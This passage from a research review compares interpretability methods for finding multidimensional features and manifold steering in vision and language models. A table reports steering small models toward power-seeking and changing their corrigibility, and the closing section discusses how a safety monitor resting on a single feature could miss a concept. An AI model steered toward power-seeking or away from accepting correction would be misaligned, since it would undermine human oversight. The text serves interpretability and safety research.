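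The three BSFs had an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97. An ordinary SAE reached about 0.53, even though the team let it use as many atoms for each feature as the feature had ambient dimensions. The SAE in this test was a vanilla BSF with one direction per block, so the result is good evidence that one-dimensional atoms cause much of the fragmentation. However, the data followed exactly the model that BSFs assume, in which activations are sums of points in small flat subspaces. The test does not show that real activations have this form.

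A researcher could also train an ordinary SAE and group its atoms afterwards. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) compared the two approaches on similar artificial data. It tested two grouping methods, both based on the statistics of the atoms' activity. The features occurred independently in one version of the data, while some tended to occur together in the other. The table gives the average R².

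| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping helps considerably when features are independent, but when they are correlated, the grouping methods can mistake two features that often occur together for parts of one manifold. The BSF does not have this problem, because it forms its groups while learning to reconstruct the data. Its score is lower than those Fel and colleagues report, perhaps partly because they reported each method at its best settings.

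### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

A multidimensional unit is not enough if the method combines its units in the wrong way. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation spaces of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Each region c has a centre μ_c and its own small subspace, spanned by the columns of W_c. A vector in the region is

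x = μ_c + W_c u + noise,

where u gives its position within the region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad subject such as film genres. Several neighbouring regions covered emotions, so MFA can tile a large concept too.

On Fel and colleagues' artificial data, MFA had an R² of only 0.38 per block. MFA assumes that every vector comes from a single region. Its weights are the probabilities that each region produced the vector, so they sum to one, and the reconstruction is a weighted average.

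Suppose a vector is the sum of points on two circles in perpendicular planes, (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 1, 0). One region, centred on the origin, can reconstruct the first point, and another can reconstruct the second. Averaging them with equal weights gives (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which is half the right length, and raising one weight lowers the other. With four such parts of equal size, the best possible average explains 44 per cent of the variance. MFA's overall R² on the artificial data levelled off at a similar value, about 0.47.

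Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces MFA had learned but represented each vector as the sum of contributions from the few subspaces that fitted it best. This raised the R² per block to 0.88, so the subspaces were useful and the problem was how MFA combined them. The modified method no longer follows MFA's probabilistic model, and Fel and colleagues call it a heuristic.

Fel and colleagues also modified SMixAE, a dictionary with multidimensional units that Francel proposed for language models in 2026. Its activation function shrinks negative values, so they allowed signed coordinates and kept only the blocks with the largest norms on each input. These changes raised its R² from 0.71 to 0.85.

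### Counting the bits in a description

No one knows the true features of real activations, and reconstruction error can't be used to choose the best block size because larger blocks always reduce it. Fel and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries by the number of bits needed to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits that specify which blocks are active, their coordinates and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

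Identifying the active units can take far fewer bits when the units are blocks. Specifying which 8 of 1,000 blocks are active takes log₂ C(1000, 8), or about 64 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE of the same size has 4,000 atoms, and specifying which 32 are active takes log₂ C(4000, 32), or about 265 bits. Both codes must also include 32 coordinates, so using blocks saves about 200 bits.

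This saving depends on the four directions in each block being needed together. If an SAE could represent each concept with one atom, four-dimensional blocks would be wasteful, because the SAE would need only about 80 bits to identify 8 atoms out of 4,000 and would send 8 coordinates instead of 32.

The team applied the comparison to DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. To decide how accurate a description had to be, they made the model's activations gradually coarser and measured its performance on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until about 20 per cent of the variance was lost, but depth estimation tolerated a loss of only about 10 per cent.

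At the 20 per cent level, the Grassmannian BSF gave shorter descriptions than an SAE for every number of blocks and active blocks tested. The best blocks had two to four dimensions. These comparisons increased the size of the blocks while keeping their number fixed, so identifying the active ones took the same number of bits. The improvement must have come from a smaller remaining error, which saved more bits than the extra coordinates added.

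For the vanilla BSF, the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions sometimes gave the shortest description. Neighbouring sizes often gave similar total description lengths, so Fel and colleagues consider the general advantage of blocks more reliable than any particular size.

### The dimensions of visual concepts

To estimate how many dimensions DINOv3's concepts use, Fel and colleagues trained BSFs with blocks of up to 16 dimensions and measured each block's stable rank, which is the total variance of its coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest direction. It is 1 if all the points lie on a line through the origin and 16 if they spread equally in all 16 directions. The average stayed between two and four, however large the blocks were. They suggest this may reflect the spatial nature of the tasks for which DINOv3's representations are useful.

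Stable rank is low whenever one direction dominates, even if many weaker ones are also in use. The results differed for effective rank, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread. For blocks with 16 dimensions, it was about 10 in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions and below 3 in the group lasso version. The same block can have a low stable rank and a high effective rank. For example, if the strongest direction has a third of the variance and the other 15 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is about 11.5.

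The figure of two to four dimensions therefore describes how concentrated a typical block is, and the block may also have many weaker directions. It does not measure intrinsic dimension, since a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a stable rank of 2.

Some blocks tracked physical properties of a scene. When the team rendered 12 objects under a simulated sun that moved across the sky, one block tracked brightness and another tracked the amount of shadow. Both were active for all 12 objects, so they seem to represent lighting separately from the objects. The norm of the brightness block closely followed the true brightness, but this is weaker evidence that brightness needs several dimensions, because activation along a single direction could vary in the same way.

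### One block for every curve angle

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 allow a more direct comparison between blocks and families of features. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on this network and found one block that, unlike any single detector, was active at every angle. As they rotated a drawn curve, the block's contribution moved around a closed loop. The first three harmonics accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the loop's variance.

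The second harmonic repeats every 180 degrees, so a neuron that reads only this harmonic responds equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Olah and colleagues had found neurons in the curve families whose responses repeat every 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues conclude that these neurons read the second harmonic. A list would need to describe them separately, but in the subspace description they are part of the same code as the ordinary curve detectors.

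Any closed loop can be split into harmonics, so the higher ones might have come from noise. To check, the team gave the block an input containing only the first harmonic, plus random noise with as much variance as everything they had removed. The table shows the share of variance in each harmonic. The last row is calculated for evenly spaced detectors with the response (1 + cos 4δ)/2, a smooth bump that reaches zero 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

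| Source | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's response to curves | 44% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| Curve block | 59% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| First harmonic plus noise | 66% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Evenly spaced bumps (calculated) | 37% | 29% | 19% | 10% |

The test rules out noise. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a summary by Fel, Kowal and Byun for Goodfire, describes the harmonics as symmetries the model has learned. Narrow tuning is a simpler explanation, because evenly spaced bumps about as wide as the curve detectors' responses have almost the same harmonics as the network.

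We should expect the harmonics, given the family of detectors that researchers already knew. The block gathers that family into one unit with shared coordinates, and nobody had to specify angle as the quantity to look for.

The curve block also shows how stable rank can understate the number of dimensions. Its first three harmonics alone span six dimensions, but the loop's stable rank is only about 3.4 if each harmonic's variance is split evenly between its sine and cosine.

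### Quadratic atoms and rotated copies

Bilinear autoencoders detect a subspace by squaring. In the version that Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, recommend for finding manifolds, the activity of an atom is

z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …,

where the v's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are weights. For a circle of radius 1 in the plane of v₁ and v₂, with both weights equal to 1, this gives cos² θ + sin² θ = 1 at every angle. The atom detects the circle, just as the norm of a block does, and projecting x onto v₁ and v₂ gives the position on it. Different atoms can use different numbers of directions, so nobody has to choose one size for all of them. A negative weight lets an atom respond to one direction only when another is weak.

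Squaring also has the drawback that x and −x produce the same activity. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the products of all pairs of entries in x, and these products do not change when x changes sign.

In a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, atoms that combined several directions gave better reconstructions than single-direction atoms. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the multi-direction atoms well. One atom responded to years and another to words related to the United States. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used an earlier version of the method in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* and found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

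Larger units did not make the dictionaries reproducible. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, agreement between individual atoms was only 15 to 50 per cent, although the dictionaries as a whole spanned nearly the same space when the penalties were similar. The team has not yet tested whether the model uses the shapes found with these atoms.

In the group crosscoders that Gorton used on InceptionV1, each dictionary entry records how a feature changes as the image rotates, which gives an order that blocks lack. But each entry has only one strength, which the encoder calculates from the unrotated image, so one still has to see which entries are active to find the angle of a curve in a particular image. Gorton suggests extending the method to changes of size or hue.

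### How blocks split and merge features

BSFs reduce feature splitting but don't eliminate it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs on the same artificial data from different random starts and counted how many blocks each feature needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Most needed one or two, and some did not reach it even with eight. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none of the shapes was inherently too difficult for one block. Changing the total number of blocks did not prevent splitting, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Every feature split when eight blocks could be active instead of four.

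In these splits, the two blocks usually represented nearly perpendicular parts of a shape, whereas SAE features tile a shape by each covering a different stretch of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the same time, and their subspaces overlapped at first and then moved apart.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, makes blocks with overlapping subspaces compete, so that they are not active on the same input. If the overlap becomes large enough, the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, the method raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

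A block can also be too large for its contents. Some three-dimensional blocks contained as many as three separate one-dimensional features. Mixing block sizes should help, and Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the best assignment of features to blocks would give a lower error. But training failed to find that assignment under any of the four selection rules they tried. With the ordinary rule, the largest blocks were selected too often because they tended to have larger norms. Correcting for size favored the smallest blocks too much. Features also tended to stay with the first block that represented them, even if it was the wrong size.

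Because of such mergers, a multidimensional block is not enough to show that a network has a multidimensional concept. The reducibility tests of Engels and colleagues could help distinguish mergers from multidimensional concepts.

### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues tested BSFs only on vision models, and they suspect that block sparsity would be a poor match for language or video. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained more encouraging results with a similar method called SASA. SASA keeps the groups with the largest norms and penalizes groups for using more dimensions than they need. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, so it only partly removed the need to choose the right group size in advance.

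The GPT-2 small experiment compared a SASA dictionary of 4,096 six-dimensional groups with three kinds of SAE that had the same total number of directions. SASA had 20 active groups per token, or 120 active coordinates, to match the SAEs' 120 active atoms. The comparison covered ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

Dalili and Mahdavi first selected the units that best detected each family, then trained a linear classifier on those units' activity to identify the particular member. The classifier was right 86 per cent of the time on average with one SASA group, and 69 per cent with up to six atoms from the best SAE. The selection rule may have disadvantaged the SAEs, because an atom that responds only to Tuesday helps identify the day but detects weekdays as a family poorly.

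They also measured absorption, in which the main units for a concept are weak or inactive on some inputs and other units represent it instead. Absorption averaged 24 per cent for SASA and 46 per cent for the best SAE. It rose to 43 per cent for SASA with two-dimensional groups, so most of SASA's advantage depended on having larger groups.

SASA's reconstructions were less accurate than the SAEs'. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions, the model lost 1.3 per cent of the activations' contribution to predicting the next token, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 per cent with the SAEs' reconstructions.

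In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi identified eight SASA groups that responded to the names of months. One contained all twelve months in a ring in calendar order. The two strongest groups accounted for 67 per cent of the activity across the eight. In an SAE for the same model, they identified 77 atoms that responded to month names, and the 12 strongest accounted for 28 per cent of the activity across those atoms. The months were therefore much less scattered in SASA than in the SAE, although the activity was still spread over several groups.

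One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of the group's space. The model may have a general representation of calendar time, or training may have put several smaller representations into one group because it had room for them. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not provide meaningful coordinates within it, and they often had to interpret the groups by hand.

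## Which description gives better labels and better interventions

A dictionary of atoms or blocks is useful only if people can tell what its units represent and use them to change what a network does. There are too many atoms to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. These labels can be accurate for every atom in a group and still miss the quantity the group represents.

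### The labels on a curve of rhymes

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a curve on which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". Goodfire also lists the 23 SAE atoms that reconstruct the curve, and none of their automatic labels mentions rhyme or sound. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", words related to absorption, the prefix "morph", boundaries between XML tags, human evolutionary history and the geometry of triangles.

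Seventeen of the 23 labels concern words or fragments spelled with "or", so someone reading them together might guess that the atoms share a spelling pattern. That guess would not explain why "car" is on the curve or why it comes before "wire". Goodfire chose this single curve as an illustration, and the post does not test whether the model uses it.

Labels miss the shared quantity because a labeller typically sees the texts that activate an atom most strongly and describes what they have in common. If the atom covers one stretch of a curve, the quantity hardly varies among those texts. Suppose an atom's activity is the cosine of the distance from its preferred angle. A labeller shown only inputs that activate the atom to at least 95 per cent of its maximum sees angles within about 18 degrees of the preferred one, or about a tenth of the circle. The labeller is then likely to describe something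 else that the examples share, such as a prefix or a subject.

This matters less when each value has a familiar name. An atom labelled "Tuesday" suggests the days of the week, but a position on the rhyme curve has no everyday name. The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same problem.

Better labels can still be built from SAE features. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) reports a pipeline that discovers manifolds from these features without supervision. A labeller could then look at examples from the whole group of features, in order, and give the curve one label instead of 23, which would also reduce the complexity tax.

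### Straight paths and curved paths

The usual way to intervene on a representation is linear steering. A researcher averages the activation vectors for two contrasting sets of inputs, such as true and false statements, and adds the difference v to an activation h:

h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The direction v is the same wherever h happens to be.

Manifold steering follows a curve s(u) instead, where u is the position along it. The researcher fits the curve to average activations for known values of the quantity. To compare the two methods, suppose we want to move from h₀, at position u₀, to h₁, at position u₁. As t goes from 0 to 1, the paths are

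straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

In a circle of radius 1, the straight path from (1, 0) to the opposite point (−1, 0) is (1 − 2t, 0), where t goes from 0 to 1. The angle stays at 0 degrees until the path reaches the centre, where the angle is undefined, and is 180 degrees from then on. The straight path skips every angle in between, while the curved path along the circle goes through them in order.

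Shorter moves cause less trouble because a straight step to the next day stays close to the circle. If the weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between neighbouring days lies at 90 per cent of the radius from the centre, compared with 62 per cent for days two apart and 22 per cent for days three apart.

### A car that jumps

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the next image of the car from the previous image and an action. The network's encoder turns each image into an activation of 64 numbers, which follows a curve as the car's position changes. The team fitted this curve and moved the activation in 20 steps from a position low in the valley to one near the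 goal.

Along the curve, the predicted images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight path, the car blurred or its position became ambiguous before it jumped to its destination. Goodfire reports that some straight paths pass through the activation for an unrelated position, which makes the car appear there.

The curve folds back on itself, so activations for distant positions can be close together. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between output distributions, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team calculated the output distributions from the same 64 numbers that define the curve. The predicted images are better evidence because the rest of the network produced them.

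### Steering Llama through weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues ran similar experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations in layer 28 for each correct answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then steered between pairs of answers in 50 steps and recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer.

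To judge whether these outputs were natural, the team fitted a second curve to the model's probabilities without any intervention. They measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it, using the distance

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. The first two columns of results give the total deviation along the path, where lower is better. The last two give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

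| Task | Deviation, straight | Deviation, curved | Correlation, straight | Correlation, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, the curved paths deviated 2.8 times less than the straight ones. They moved probability from each answer to the next, while the straight paths made it jump between answers that were not neighbours. In the weekday example in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path also led the model to predict tokens that were not weekdays.

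The team also worked in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the resulting paths matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight paths. For ages, the R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight paths. Because the search did not aim for the activation curve, these results are stronger evidence that the curve matters than the steering scores alone.

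The method also works on surfaces. In one task, the prompt was a random walk through words placed on a 5 × 5 grid. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions in that direction on the grid and left the other coordinate nearly unchanged.

Both paths have the same endpoints, so these comparisons concern only what happens between them. Someone who just wants to replace Monday with Friday can insert the average for Friday and needs neither path. The baseline was also a single straight path, and a list of features allows stronger interventions. Someone with an ordered family of atoms could also follow the curve, by turning each atom down while turning the next one up.

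In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, a second team (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and did not find the same advantage. The deviation for weekdays was 0.1011 with a fitted curve and 0.1014 with a straight path. The curve was slightly better for letters and slightly worse for months and ages. Both methods made the target day the model's top answer for only 29 per cent of pairs, so they may have scored alike partly because neither changed the model's output very much.

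Oozeer and colleagues' own method learns the geometry from the model's output probabilities. It needs a list of possible answers, but not labelled averages or an order. It reached the target day for 76 per cent of pairs and reduced the deviation to 0.0085. For letters and ages, however, its paths were less natural than either baseline's. They point out that the comparison is uneven, since their method replaces the whole activation vector and the others change only 64 dimensions. It therefore remains unclear how much better a fitted curve is than a straight line on these tasks.

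### Changing the mean without changing the spread

A straight path can also change something the researcher didn't mean to change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve.

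They then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Steering along the straight path made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along the fitted curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. An independent reproduction found the same difference.

A midpoint can have the right mean but the wrong spread. For example, an equal mixture of the two original distributions has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. The model's predictions need not be exactly this mixture, but averaging two belief distributions gives a different result from a single distribution centered between them.

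The model's predictions can also become broad without intervention. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, its predictions broadened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path is a poor way to produce a confident prediction of 500, but the uncertainty it creates may resemble a state the model enters by itself.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a family of linear probes, one for each of nine means. Steering along the difference between the probes for means of 300 and 700 had the same problem as the straight path. Following the probe directions in order kept the spread steady, but only between means of about 300 and 500, so an ordered family of directions can do part of what the curve does.

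Curves for separate quantities may not combine by simple addition. The team fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two shifts to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. The predictions did not match the real activations, so a researcher who wanted to control both quantities would need to map the whole surface of activations across their combinations. The study covers only numerical prompts, where the quantities are easy to vary and their true values are easy to know.

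### Behaviours and personalities

Few behaviours have an obvious scale like the days of the week. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a curved steering method on eight behaviours and traits in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The method represents activations using products of their entries, takes a straight step in that representation and converts the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space.

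The first four rows of the table give the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behaviour. The other rows give the increase in a language-model judge's score out of 100. Corrigibility is a willingness to accept correction from people.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
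| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method did better in ten of the 16 comparisons and worse in five. In Llama, each method did better in four comparisons, although Raval and colleagues describe the curved method's advantage as consistent. Some of the largest gaps in Phi may also come from a weak baseline. Linear steering barely affected Phi's choices, but it changed the traits by 61 to 90 points, so straight directions can have a strong effect on that model.

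Curvature seems to explain some of the variation. On artificial data, Raval and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly when curvature was low, and that linear steering failed when it was high. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, found a similar pattern when they steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters between pairs of personas. They mapped about 2,000 personas and steered through a chain of neighbouring ones, so they didn't need to arrange the personas along a known scale. For the pairs with the most strongly curved paths, this raised a score for the coherence of Llama's responses from 0.58 to 0.72. Where the space was nearly flat, all the methods performed about equally well. Human raters gave steering through neighbours 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and linear steering 3.41.

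### What single features do well

Linear steering has a good record in practice. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites studies in which it reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), made answers more truthful, changed a model's character traits and controlled whether it refused requests. The paper notes that results vary between concepts and datasets.

Sometimes adding a second straight direction is enough to improve an intervention, without modelling a curve. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared one combined sycophancy vector with separate vectors for facts and opinions, which span a two-dimensional subspace. The combined vector reduced sycophancy to 11 per cent on facts and 14 per cent on opinions, while the separate vectors reduced it to 9 and 7 per cent.

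Single features also have a large advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the possible values and their order to fit their curves, but a dictionary of features requires neither. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 10 million features. Goodfire, which argues for geometric methods, acknowledges that SAEs are valuable because they can break a model down at scale without supervision.

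A 2026 test on Gemma-2-2B suggested that features might give a clearer picture of a curve than raw activations. The test used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but has features that predict the outputs of several later layers. The weekdays formed a circle in the raw activations, the transcoder's features and the model's output probabilities. But the raw activations for all seven days had cosine similarities close to 1, while the features clearly separated neighbouring days from distant ones.

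Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic pointed out that the comparison was unfair, because a transcoder can remove the average that all the activation vectors share. A large shared average hides differences in direction. If we add a perpendicular vector of length 10 to every point on a circle of radius 1, even opposite points have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting the average restores it to −1. Doing the same to the activations in the test made the gap much smaller, though the features still had the tidiest pattern, with positive similarities only between neighbouring days. The test shows that features can preserve the circle clearly, but it did not include steering, so it does not show that they give better control.

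### When a safety claim rests on one feature

A researcher might cite an inactive feature as evidence that a model is not representing something dangerous. That inference is risky if the feature covers only part of a quantity. Suppose eight atoms divide a circle evenly and only one is active at a time. Each atom is then inactive on seven eighths of the inputs where the quantity is present. The researcher would have to check all eight atoms to show that the quantity is absent.

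The same concern applies to concepts that have several directions but no known curve. *Sweep Less, Steer More* cites evidence that refusal occupies a multidimensional cone, so a test along one direction could miss changes along the others. In the sycophancy study, Llama represented sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions separately, while Gemma's representations of the two were much more unified. A direction that covers both in one model may therefore cover only one in another.

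An active feature is better evidence that something is present than that the feature controls the behaviour its label describes. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a linear probe on Llama 3.1 70B almost perfectly distinguished headings for code from headings for reasoning, but how well a direction separated the headings did not reliably predict how well it controlled the model.

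Successful steering can be misleading too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the atoms that most easily changed refusal had dictionary neighbours about 3.4 times more closely aligned with the refusal direction than the neighbours of the hardest atoms to steer. This is consistent with the neighbours contributing to the effect. If they do, the result doesn't show that the labelled atom controls refusal alone.

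These studies give reasons to test groups of features, and to intervene on them as well as read them. They do not show that a safety monitor has missed a dangerous state because the state lay on a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts they have yet to test, and say it is unclear whether manifolds are the right way to describe these concepts.
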